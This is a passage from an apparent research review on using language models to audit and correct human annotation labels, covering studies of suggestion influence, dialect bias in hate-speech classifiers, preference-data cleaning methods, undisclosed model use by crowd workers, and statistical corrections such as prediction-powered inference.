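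The conference abstract by Gutiérrez and colleagues reports no large shift away from human consensus, because annotations matched the consensus about equally well with and without suggestions (0.64 and 0.63). The full paper is rightly more cautious. The consensus for each clip combined all six annotations, including the one being scored and those made with suggestions, so if the suggestions had changed people's answers, they would have changed the consensus too.

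The entropy result is also weaker than it looks, because the measure mixes disagreement between annotators with changes over the course of a clip. The researchers divided each clip into 25-second intervals, pooled the labels from all intervals and annotators in a condition, and measured how varied they were. For example, one annotator might label both halves of a clip "normal" while another labels both halves "abnormal". If suggestions lead both annotators to label the first half "normal" and the second half "abnormal", they now agree completely, but entropy is unchanged because the pooled labels are still half "normal" and half "abnormal".

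The editing records give better evidence that the volunteers used their own judgement. They changed the label on half of the suggestions, and changed the normal or abnormal label on 32%. They also adjusted, split and merged suggested events but never deleted one, so the program may still have influenced what they counted as an event. Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say their sample is too small to detect the loss of minority interpretations.

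#### Semantic frames in television news

Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* that model assistance increased the variety of labels. They studied FrameNet, a project that links words to frames, which are typical scenes with their participants. "Buy" and "sell" can describe the same transaction but belong to different frames because they present it from different sides. Several frames may be defensible for one word.

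Five trained annotators first labelled sentences from Brazilian television news without help. They then revised the output of LOME, a program built on a language model, for sentences that others in the group had labelled in the first phase. The average number of different frames per document rose from 67.9 to 80.9. Annotators accepted 6.6% of LOME's suggestions in full, deleted about 20% and changed most of the others.

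Most of this increase came from labelling more text. The number of frames per sentence barely changed (3.80 without assistance and 3.74 with it), while the number of words that annotators labelled rose by 24%. In one document, the annotator working alone labelled three sentences, with 12 different frames, while the annotator who revised LOME's output covered 20 sentences, with 83 frames. That document accounts for almost half of the total increase. Two others, in which annotators also covered many more sentences with assistance, account for most of the rest. In the remaining nine documents, the combined count rose only from 685 to 698, or about 2%.

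LOME also influenced the final labels. The researchers scored how similar the annotations were in meaning, with 1 for identical. Annotations by people working alone had an average similarity of 0.63 to LOME's output, while the annotations people made by revising that output had a similarity of 0.78 to it. The revised annotations had a similarity of 0.75 to those by people working alone. Belcavello and colleagues take this last figure as a sign that assistance preserved human judgement, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two people's independent annotations of the same sentences would be.

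As in the housing study, the unassisted phase always came first, so practice may have helped annotators label more words in the second phase.

### Why the results differ

The studies conflict partly because they measured different kinds of variety. The FrameNet study counted the frames in a document, and only one person labelled each sentence in each phase, so it could not show whether several people would have chosen the same frames. Schroeder and colleagues compared five people's labels for the same quote.

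Suggestions can increase the number of themes each annotator uses while reducing the differences between annotators. For example, five annotators might each assign a different theme to a quote. If a model then suggests three themes, and all five annotators replace their own theme with all three, each annotator uses three themes instead of one. But the annotators no longer disagree, and at least two of the original five themes have disappeared from the data. The growth in frames and in "basing decisions on data" could both come from people adding labels they would not have thought of alone.

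The quality of the suggestions probably also matters. LOME often omitted parts of an annotation that FrameNet requires, so its output needed work before anyone could use it. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators could accept GPT-4's themes unchanged, and they rated them between "somewhat" and "overall" helpful. If people adopt suggestions more readily when they look finished, annotators will converge more on contested questions as models improve. None of these studies compared weaker and stronger models closely enough to establish that, and the language models they used are now old.

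Expertise is another possible cause. The FrameNet annotators were trained in the method and co-authored the paper, whereas Schroeder and colleagues hired crowd workers with no connection to the conversations. They suggest that specialists, or people from the communities concerned, might resist suggestions more. They also suggest that showing the model's confidence or alternative answers might weaken the effect, but they did not test either idea.

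For a subjective dataset, Schroeder and colleagues' experiment should carry the most weight. It had by far the largest sample of the studies on contested labels and a control group that saw no suggestions, and five people judged each quote. The video and FrameNet studies show that annotators will edit suggestions heavily when they need to. Neither establishes that disagreement among annotators survives when they see suggestions, and the video study acknowledges this limitation.

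### Reviewing labels that a model has flagged

All five studies had people review a model's suggestions. None had them review human labels that a model had flagged as wrong, as reviewers do in an LLM audit. Audit reviewers may see two competing answers instead of one. They could anchor on the annotator's label and leave it unchanged. The flag could instead make them more likely to change the label, because they may take it to mean that someone has already found a mistake. Reviewers might also learn that many flags are correct and start approving them with less thought.

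Reviewers in the studies by Nahum and colleagues and by Chochlakis and colleagues did not know which label was the model's. This makes their verdicts more trustworthy, but it also removes the pressure a reviewer would feel in an ordinary audit, so these studies do not measure the model's influence on reviewers.

Beck and colleagues' experiment comes closest in form, since reviewers had to decide whether an existing answer was correct. Its result on effort suggests that reviewers may accept a model's corrections to save work if accepting takes one click but keeping the annotator's label requires a written reason. A form that demands extra work for every change could leave real errors in place. Making both choices equally easy would avoid this imbalance.

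A direct test would need human labels that have already been checked. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' textual inference dataset could supply them, because its annotators have already withdrawn some of their labels and stood by the rest. Researchers could randomly assign reviewers to see each label either with no flag or with a flag indicating that a model chose a different answer. They would then count how many withdrawn labels and how many defended labels each group changed. To separate the effect of the flag from its accuracy, they could place some flags at random. If reviewers changed a larger share of the defended labels with random flags than of those with no flag, the flag itself would have caused the difference.

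## Experiments that train models on changed labels

People usually train another model on the changed labels, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. On factual tasks, Nahum and colleagues found that the later model improved when the auditor's confidence was high. Improvement is harder to define for hate speech and preferences, and most of the experiments measure it with yet another model.

An experiment on bias amplification also needs a control, the same classifier trained on the original human labels. Without it, nobody can tell whether human labels would have produced the same bias or a worse one.

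### Hate speech classifiers and dialect

Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on the models' labels for each dataset. They ran the classifiers on tweets in African American English and in Standard American English. The classifiers more often put the African American English tweets into categories such as "hate", "offensive" and "abuse". They also flagged a larger share of the harmless tweets in African American English than of those in Standard American English.

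The models labelled the datasets from scratch. This produces the same labels as the most extreme form of automated correction, which replaces every human label that differs from the model's, regardless of the model's confidence. A confidence threshold would keep more of the human labels, and probably some of their influence on the classifier.

The abstract reports the direction of both gaps but doesn't compare them with the results of classifiers trained on the original human labels. That comparison matters because classifiers trained on human labels also show a dialect gap. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) tested classifiers trained on five human-labelled datasets, and in almost every case they flagged tweets in language associated with Black authors more often than those in language associated with white authors. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in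 Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that such classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English.

Suppose a classifier trained on human labels wrongly flags 10% of harmless tweets in African American English and 5% of those in Standard American English. A classifier trained on a model's labels might flag 14% and 5%, which would be amplification, or 7% and 5%, which would be an improvement. Okpala and Cheng's finding is consistent with both results. It shows that replacing human labels with those of GPT-4 or Llama 3 does not remove the dialect gap, but it doesn't show that the gap grows.

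Training a classifier can amplify bias in human labels even if nobody changes them. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) write that annotators' perceptions of toxicity correlate highly with signs of African American English, and that classifiers tend to amplify this correlation. They trained a classifier to detect toxicity while suppressing cues to dialect. This substantially reduced false positives on African American English and barely affected how well the classifier detected hate speech.

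Okpala and Cheng also tried mentioning the dialect in the prompt, and the models assigned even more of the African American English tweets to the negative categories. Human annotators, by contrast, were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap, Card and colleagues made them aware that it was in African American English. An instruction that makes human annotators fairer can therefore have the reverse effect on a model, so a team should test such an instruction before adding it to an audit prompt. Current models may respond differently from GPT-4 and Llama 3.

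### Minority labels after two rounds of models

Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, tracked minority labels through labelling by models and then training on the resulting labels. The four datasets covered sentiment, social norms, hate speech and offensive posts, and had three to five human labels per text. GPT-3.5 and four open models labelled the same texts from scratch. Each model answered under five randomness settings, which stood in for five annotators. The prompt asked for the opinion of a randomly chosen member of a diverse group.

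On all four datasets, GPT-3.5 matched the human majority most often and the minority least often. The second result mostly follows from the first, because a label that matches the majority cannot also match the minority. A more informative result is that GPT-3.5's five answers often agreed on texts that divided people, sometimes on a label no person had chosen. For example, one post said that life is hard enough without being gay as well. One annotator labelled it "not offensive" and two chose "maybe", but GPT-3.5 answered "offensive" all five times.

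The effect on whole datasets was less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Its appendix gives the ratio of the most common label to the second most common, for human labels and for the five models' labels:

| Dataset | Human labels | Models' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1.69 | 1.38 |
| Social norms | 1.90 | 3.45 |
| Hate speech | 6.72 | 1.67 |
| Offensive posts | 1.64 | 4.06 |

The models' labels were more lopsided than people's on two datasets and more even on the other two. On the hate speech dataset, which has only two labels, people's labels split about 87% to 13% and the models' about 63% to 37%. Label entropy across the dataset would have risen from 0.56 to 0.95. A builder who checked only entropy would think the models had added variety, when they had called many posts "hate" that people had labelled "not hate".

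Das, de Langis and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on the models' labels, with a separate output for each simulated annotator. On the sentiment and social norms datasets, RoBERTa's predictions were more lopsided than the labels it was trained on, and some minority labels disappeared. This agrees with the theory of amplification, but predictions can also lose variety when a model is trained on human labels, so the comparison doesn't show whether human labels would have preserved more of it.

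The predictions stayed closer to the original spread when the researchers sorted each text's labels, so that one output always learned the lowest label and another the highest. Sorting did not help when one label was far more common than the rest. It also breaks the link between an output and a particular annotator, so it would not suit anyone who wants to model individual annotators.

#### An experiment with the missing control

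For preferences, Das, de Langis and colleagues did train the same classifier separately on human labels and on language model labels. In one dataset, people and GPT-3 each chose the more positive or more negative sentence from a pair. In the other, people and several language models compared pairs of answers to questions. The table shows how often the trained classifiers correctly predicted preferences that were not in their training data.

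| Trained on | Sentences: people's / model's preferences | Answers: people's / model's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| People's preferences | 49% / 33% | 80% / 67% |
| A model's preferences | 34% / 66% | 69% / 75% |

Training the classifier on a model's preferences lowered its accuracy at predicting people's preferences by 15 percentage points on the sentences and 11 on the answers. An accuracy of 34% on the sentences is about what guessing would achieve if the three options (the first sentence, the second or a tie) were equally common.

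The paper concludes that models' preferences may be easier to learn than people's. Its figures support this for the sentences (66% against 49%) but not for the answers (75% against 80%). GPT-3 tended to choose the sentence with the more emotionally loaded words, a simple rule for a classifier to learn. People's choices showed no such pattern. If a team cleaning a dataset replaces human labels with a model's and then tests on held-out labels from the same model, accuracy can rise just because the new labels are simpler, even if they are no more correct.

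### How a flipped preference acts on training

Developers use preference data in post-training in two main ways. They can train a reward model to score responses and then train the language model to produce high-scoring ones. Or they can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Both usually assume that the probability of a person preferring response *A* to response *B* is

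*p* = σ(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))

where *r* is a response's reward and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)). The training loss for a pair in which the person chose *A* is −log *p*. Each training step raises the reward of *A* relative to *B*, with a force proportional to 1 − *p*, so the model learns most from the pairs it finds surprising.

Flipping the label swaps *A* and *B*. Suppose the model already gives the chosen response a probability of 0.8. The original label pushes the rewards further apart with a weight of 0.2, while the flipped label pushes them together with a weight of 0.8. A wrongly flipped label therefore does the most damage where the model had already learned the preference well.

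Correction can also reverse a majority preference, as it could for the contested comments. If annotators preferred a concise response to a detailed one in 60 of 100 similar pairs, a reward model that fits their labels gives the concise response an advantage of log(60/40), or 0.41. If an auditor biased toward detail flips 30 of those 60 labels, the advantage becomes −0.85. If the auditor removes those 30 pairs instead, it is −0.29, so the reward model still scores the detailed response higher.

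#### Flipping inside the training method

A training method can have the same effect without altering the file. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a probability ε that each pair's label is the wrong way round. They cite an earlier finding that a 10% increase in flipped preferences can reduce a trained model's win rate by 30%. Their version of DPO replaces the ordinary weight 1 − *p* with

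(1 − *p*) × (1 − 2ε)*p* / [(1 − 2ε)*p* + ε]

When the model favors neither option in a pair (*p* = 0.5), the weight is 0.5 if ε is 0, 0.3 if ε is 0.2, and zero if ε is 0.5. If ε is 0.8, the weight is −0.3, so the model is trained toward the option the annotator rejected.

The method estimates ε from the lengths of the two responses, how improbable they are under the language model, and the difference in their rewards. It assumes that annotators share one underlying intention and that noise comes from outside causes such as distraction or tampering. It could therefore treat the labels of an annotator who reliably prefers short answers as switched. Comparing the dataset before and after training would not reveal this, because the labels themselves do not change.

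### Thirteen ways of cleaning preference data

Yeh and Li ran the broadest comparison of cleaning methods, covering 13 of them on four preference datasets. Two are the GPT-4o methods described earlier, which remove or flip the pairs it disputes. Six use reward models, including a committee of six public ones that flags a pair by majority or by unanimous vote. The other five use rules of thumb about the prompts and responses. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each version of the data, and a reward model that had taken no part in the cleaning scored the trained models' responses. These are the average scores for some of the methods:

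| Cleaning | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority of committee, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of committee, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Whole committee, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

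Removing the pairs that a majority of the committee disputed gave the best score of all 13 methods on every dataset. Flipping the labels was mostly harmful. Five methods had both a flipping and a removing version, and each version was compared with the uncleaned data 20 times. Flipping raised the score in three of those comparisons, and removal raised it in 13.

Yeh and Li's explanation is that many disputed pairs have problems that flipping the label can't fix. They read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings, vague questions, and a request for product descriptions that included no product data. Neither response to such a prompt is likely to be good, so the model learns little whichever one is labeled as better. Some of the other flagged pairs were already labeled correctly, so flipping them introduced errors.

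The Anthropic-HH pairs on which GPT-4o and the committee disagreed usually had two responses of similar quality, and in some, both responses suggested something harmful. GPT-4o had to prefer one response, so it kept about half of these pairs. The committee tended to split, which made it more likely to remove them.

The last row of the table is harder to explain. The majority rule removes every pair that the whole committee disputes, plus those that only a majority disputes. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the unanimously disputed pairs cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing the additional pairs as well raised it to 8.48. If the score mainly reflected label quality, removing the most clearly wrong labels should not have cut it almost in half. The table gives no margins of error, and part of this swing may be chance variation between training runs.

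Yeh and Li repeated majority-vote removal with seven other training algorithms and four other base models, and it raised the score in 41 of the 48 combinations. Most of the failures were on HelpSteer2, where the score fell from 6.92 to 4.31 with one algorithm.

### Models that judge the results of cleaning

Two kinds of model evaluated the cleaned data, and each could share the preferences of the models that cleaned it. The first was GPT-4o, which had also done some of the cleaning, using the same prompt. It compared responses from models trained on cleaned and uncleaned data, and the win-tie rate is how often the model trained on cleaned data won or tied.

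After GPT-4o flipped the labels it judged wrong, the win-tie rate was above 0.5 on all four datasets (0.570, 0.585, 0.625 and 0.515), but the reward score fell on each. This would be expected if GPT-4o gave higher ratings to models that had learned its own preferences.

There are other explanations, though. If the win-tie rate counts a tie as a success, as its name implies, two equally good models that tie on 20% of prompts would each score 0.6, so the break-even point is above 0.5. GPT-4o also judged only 200 prompts per dataset, so a rate of 0.57 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

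Methods that didn't involve GPT-4o show the same pattern. After majority-vote flipping on PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward score halved but the win-tie rate was still 0.55. When GPT-4o removed pairs from Anthropic-HH, it then gave the trained model a win-tie rate of 0.49, lower than the rates for all but one of the other methods. The results don't show that GPT-4o favoured models trained on data it had cleaned, but they can't rule it out because the experiment didn't separate its roles as cleaner and judge.

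The reward score has a similar weakness. It came from a reward model that was separate from the committee but the same kind of tool, and Kim and colleagues found that different models share many errors. If the scoring model and the committee both favor long, well-formatted answers, removing pairs in which annotators chose the shorter answer will raise the score whether or not people prefer the result. Yeh and Li checked their findings with alternative reward models, which protects against the biases of a single model but not against biases that reward models share.

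They also compared GPT-4o's verdicts with people's, using 50 examples from Anthropic-HH and majority-vote removal, and found close agreement. This supports GPT-4o's verdicts for only one of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. As Yeh and Li acknowledge, preference data has no ground truth, so their benchmark cannot show how many flagged labels were wrong or how many wrong labels the methods missed.

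GPT-4 supplied the original ratings in UltraFeedback, so cleaning that dataset replaces a model's preferences, not human ones. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared those ratings with those of a specialised reward model and found that the two often conflicted, so a change that counts as a correction under one model can count as an error under another.

### When corrected labels become the ground truth

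*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's corrections as the standard for judging other labels, and is meant to save human effort. An LLM labels all the pairs from scratch, and a reward model trained on those labels ranks the pairs by how strongly its scores support each label. The system automatically flips the labels at the very bottom and sends others near the bottom to people. It then trains a new reward model and repeats the process.

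To test the system, the researchers took its "human" answers from two existing datasets, HH-RLHF (which Yeh and Li call Anthropic-HH) and TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts. Because these datasets contain mistakes, the researchers first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped every label it contradicted. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They used the resulting labels as the ground truth in every experiment.

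Researchers trained language models on several versions of the labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each model's responses to about 4,000 test prompts per dataset with those of a model that had not been trained on preferences.

| Training labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after flipping | 55.7% | 60.2% |
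| RLTHF, starting from GPT-4o's labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |

The third row is called "Human" in the paper's main results, and the original human labels appear only in an appendix. The paper's main claim is that the system matches full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human effort, but a model had reversed a fifth to a quarter of the "human" labels in that comparison. The "human" answers used by the system came from the same altered files.

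Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues argue that flipping must have corrected more labels than it spoiled, because the win rates rose. The rise of 0.8 percentage points on TL;DR is too small to distinguish from chance. The rise of 4.7 points on HH-RLHF is larger than chance would readily produce, and it shows that Claude preferred the results. But Claude's instructions were to give the ranking that most people would give, and a model improves by that standard if it learns to ignore a minority's preferences. The win rate could therefore rise whether flipping corrected mistakes or overwrote minority preferences.

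The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. The final reward model agreed with the ground truth on 91.8% of the HH-RLHF test pairs. If the test labels were flipped at the same rate as the rest, the model agreed with the original annotators on between 67% and 83% of the pairs. The figure would be 83% if all the model's errors fell on flipped labels, where disagreeing with the new label means agreeing with the original annotator, and 67% if none did.

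The flipped labels are also easier to predict by construction. The first reward model failed to fit a quarter of the labels, and the researchers changed exactly those labels to match its predictions. A second reward model of the same kind should fit the changed dataset more easily, whatever the reason for the original disagreements.

Unlike an LLM audit, this correction moved unusual preferences towards the pattern most common among the annotators, because the reward model that flipped the labels had learned from those annotators' own labels. The risk is more that labels become homogeneous than that they take on an outside model's opinions. The system also still needed human labels. In a test without them, five rounds of retraining left accuracy on HH-RLHF almost unchanged (75.0% to 75.7%), while adding human labels each round raised it to 87.7%.

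#### How many preferences are wrong

Different tools flag very different shares of the same dataset. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) applied Cleanlab, a program based on confident learning, to HH-RLHF and flagged 39% of it as potentially noisy, whereas the reward model contradicted 25%. A gap of 14 percentage points between two competent methods suggests that the flags don't only identify errors.

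A filter can reject far more than that if it applies a different criterion from the one the annotators used. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to find pairs in which the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. Only 8% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 16% of those in PKU-SafeRLHF qualified. The paper calls the mismatch label noise, but explains that the labels mean something else. In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators had marked the safer of two responses, and both could be unsafe. In HH-RLHF, a rejected response could be safe but less helpful. Removing these pairs makes sense for a safety dataset, but it would be wrong to count them as annotators' errors or flip their labels.

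### Whether cleaning removes some groups' preferences

Neither Yeh and Li nor Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues report whose labels the cleaning changed or how well the trained models served different groups. No study appears to have measured this loss directly for preference data. Researchers would need to know each annotator's group and test the trained models against held-out preferences from each group. Several papers from 2026 provide partial evidence.

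In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) excluded highly inconsistent annotators, without using a language model to choose which labels to drop. This changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers support this kind of filtering because people often answer survey questions without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot, and they argue that such answers are not preferences that need protecting. This is a fair argument against keeping every label. But the inconsistency was biased in one direction, so removing it shifts the results as well as reducing noise. Builders who filter this way should check whether the excluded annotators come disproportionately from one group.

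*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates its annotators, so each annotator's group is known. The three groups of 20 prefer concise, detailed and technical responses respectively, and follow their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. The experiment tests what happens when developers average conflicting preferences into one reward. It involves no cleaning, but its design would suit a test of cleaning because the researchers know which labels are slips (the remaining 15% to 20%) and which express a group's real preference. Cleaning that worked properly would remove the slips at similar rates in all three groups and keep the other labels.

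Newer cleaning methods still tend to assume that one preference is correct. *CleanRM* (October 2026) uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate how the error rate varies between pairs of responses, which improves on methods that treat every label as equally likely to be wrong. In one of its examples, annotators who value emotional validation or unobtrusive support may choose a different response from the one the "true preference" favours, and the paper counts their choice as noise. But someone who wants comfort before advice has not made a mistake, and would probably give the same answer again.

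*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model for a cultural minority on the minority's labels that conflict with a general reward model's scores. It discards the pairs on which the two agree, which leaves about a third to a half of the minority's training data. The paper treats the remaining labels as evidence of distinctive preferences and reports that training on them uses the data more efficiently. Some of these labels must be ordinary mistakes, since disagreement with a general model doesn't prove that a preference is cultural. But a cleaning method that relied on the same general model would do the reverse, flagging these pairs and keeping only the labels on which the minority agrees with everyone else.

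## Records and statistical methods that limit the damage

Researchers can measure what a correction removed only if the earlier labels still exist, and dataset builders often overwrite them. If the builders publish one gold label per item and withhold the individual votes, nobody can tell whether a correction changed a unanimous label or settled a split vote. Annotators may also have consulted a language model without telling anyone, so the original labels can already be partly a model's work.

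### What papers leave out

Kunilovskaya and colleagues surveyed 1,603 papers published at the main language-processing venues between 2018 and 2025. The papers usually report how annotators were recruited (90.4% of tasks), their expertise (86.5%) and how many items they labelled (86.0%). They rarely report the annotators' language proficiency (24.0%) or training (18.7%). Reporting improved steadily until 2021, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial immediate improvement when the field introduced a reporting checklist in 2022.

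A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted these details. On a test set of 41 papers, it matched the agreed human answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other (79.2%). The true rates may be lower, because the researchers searched for papers that mention annotation prominently. A step that a paper doesn't report may also still have happened.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reports similar gaps in studies where people judge long machine-written texts. Its manual review of 284 papers, with model-assisted analysis of more than 1,800 others, found that papers often don't make clear who gave the judgements or what the judgements measured. In education research, *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) objects to papers that say only that annotators discussed their disagreements until they agreed. Unless a paper explains how the annotators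 settled each dispute, readers can't tell whether the annotators fixed mistakes or dropped a defensible reading.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues' categories cover human annotation, so their survey can't show how often dataset builders correct labels with a model without reporting it. The researchers recommend separate reporting standards for machine annotation.

### Annotators who use a model without saying so

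The best recent figures on undisclosed use of language models come from written survey answers, not labels. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a study from July and August 2025 in which the researchers paid 250 people in the United States to answer questions about drones and privacy, and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. The researchers suspected participants of using a language model if they copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted to using one.

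On the same five-minute survey, the researchers suspected 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic research, and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Nobody on Prolific admitted it. The researchers couldn't confirm any individual case, and each percentage comes from about 50 people. Some Mechanical Turk participants may also have been working together, since 40.8% had closely related internet addresses.

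The suspected answers to one open-ended question covered a median of four themes each, compared with one for the other answers, but they were more alike in meaning. Annotators who all adopt the same model's suggestions can produce this pattern too.

Asking people not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among 50 Prolific participants who received that request, although the comparison group had only four suspected users. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well. At least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

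Some model-written text stays in research data. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed model-written responses. Most of the 44 had excluded these responses, but six had kept some without marking them or treating them differently.

Undisclosed use is probably harder to detect in labelling. A worker who asks a chatbot whether a comment is offensive and then clicks a button pastes nothing into the form, so Xu and Malkin's pasting tests would miss it.

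### A record that makes correction reversible

Builders can make an audit reversible by leaving the original labels untouched and storing its results separately. They need an entry for every label the model examined, including those it accepted. The table shows a possible entry for the comment "You're being ridiculous."

| What to record | Example | What a later user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
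| Original labels | Annotators 17 and 58: offensive; annotator 42: not offensive | Restore the labels and measure lost variety |
| Model | Exact version, date and randomness settings | Find every label that a faulty version changed |
| Prompt | Full text, with definitions and worked examples | Check whether the model and annotators answered the same question |
| Model's label and confidence | Not offensive, 0.96, averaged over four runs | Apply a stricter threshold |
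| Action | Flipped, filtered, kept or sent for review | Undo one kind of change and keep the others |
| Reviewer | Reviewer 4 saw the model's label, approved the change and gave a reason | Judge how independent the review was |

The entries for the model and prompt follow the machine annotation guidance of Kunilovskaya and colleagues, who also recommend recording the rules for turning outputs into labels and the steps taken to validate them. The reviewer entry should state whether the reviewer saw the model's label, because Schroeder and colleagues found that labels from people who had seen a model's suggestions greatly inflated that model's measured performance.

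In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, someone who distrusts the audit could use this record to recheck only the 110 flipped labels. If the audit removed items instead of relabeling them, the builders also need to keep the removed texts.

Many users will load whichever column the dataset presents as the answer and never open the record. Builders can reduce this problem by releasing the corrected labels as a separate, clearly named version.

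### Correcting an estimate with a random human sample

Some users need only a total, such as the share of comments that people find offensive. They can correct a total without checking every label. People label a random sample, and the researcher uses the sample to estimate the model's average error:

corrected estimate = mean of all the model's labels + mean of (human label − model label) in the sample

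Suppose a model labels 10,000 comments and marks 15% as offensive. People then label a random 200 without seeing the model's labels. They mark 60 as offensive (30%), while the model marked 32 of the same 200 (16%). The average difference is 14 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 15% + 14%, or 29%.

The human sample alone would have given 30%. The formula lowers this slightly because the sample happened to contain a larger share of comments that the model labels offensive than the full dataset does.

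The model's labels make the estimate more precise only if they track the human ones. If the model and the people differed on 40 of the 200 comments (34 in one direction and 6 in the other), the 95% margin of error would be 5.9 points, compared with 6.4 for the human labels alone. If they differed on only 12 (10 and 2), the margin would be a little over three points. This approach is called prediction-powered inference, and statisticians have extended it from averages to regressions.

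The correction depends on how the researchers choose the sample. If people label only the comments that an audit flagged, the model's average error on those comments is a poor guide to its error on the rest. Researchers can still oversample flagged comments if they know each comment's chance of selection and weight it by the inverse of that chance, so that a comment with a one-in-five chance counts five times.

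The human labels must also be independent of the model. If a share of them are copies of the model's own labels, the measured difference shrinks by that share. At Xu and Malkin's two rates of suspected use, 8% and 83.7%, the 14-point correction would fall to 12.9 or 2.3 points. Rates for labelling may be quite different.

The method does not change the individual labels. It shows that the model missed many comments people find offensive, but not which ones, and a classifier trained on the 10,000 labels would still learn from a dataset in which 15% of comments are labelled "offensive".

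### How often model labels change a research conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured the effect of skipping this correction. They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion, deliberately or by accident, because of how the researcher configured the model.

The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies and had 18 models label the texts from scratch with several prompts each, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on the model's labels, and checked whether both led to the same conclusion at the usual significance threshold (p < 0.05).

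| Error | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive: only the model's labels show a difference | 26% | 26% |
| False negative: only the human labels show a difference | 32% | 59% |
| Reversal: the two show opposite differences | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the three error rates, which gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels show a difference and those where they don't. Random labels would give a risk of about 53%, so the smallest models were barely better than chance. Even when a model's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model.

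A false positive can arise when a model's errors differ between the groups being compared. Suppose people would call 10% of comments offensive in each of two dialects, but a model calls 10% offensive in one and 14% in the other. With 2,000 comments per dialect, this false difference is highly statistically significant, and adding more comments makes it more significant.

Some of the errors are less serious than they sound. Baumann and colleagues count a false negative if the human labels give p = 0.04 and the model's labels give p = 0.06, although the two results hardly differ. Errors were most common near the significance threshold but remained frequent far from it.

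By choosing among the models and prompts the study tested, a dishonest researcher could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, hide 98.1% of the real differences and reverse 68.3% of them. Using only the seven best models reduced the first two figures to about 70%.

Higher labelling accuracy generally lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not eliminate it. On one task, some labels with an F1 of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Agreement between human annotators did not predict the risk.

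#### The trade-off between false positives and missed effects

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels to reduce the risk. Without a statistical correction, 30% to 38% of the hypotheses with no real difference produced false positives, even when researchers replaced some of the model's labels with human ones. (In the full set of tasks, the rates for individual models were 26% to 33%.) With 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate was about 10%.

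Two correction methods also reduced false positives. Design-based supervised learning combines the model's labels with a human-labeled sample whose selection probabilities are known. Confidence-driven inference has people label more of the items the model is expected to get wrong, then weights the results to account for the uneven sampling. With 100 human labels, the second method brought false positives down to the intended 5%.

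Both methods missed real differences much more often than simply mixing human and model labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. This is because a small human sample leaves a lot of uncertainty, which a valid method has to include. In the offensive-comments example, the corrected estimate was 29%, give or take about six points. The uncorrected estimate would be wrong, at 15%, despite its much smaller margin of 0.7 points.

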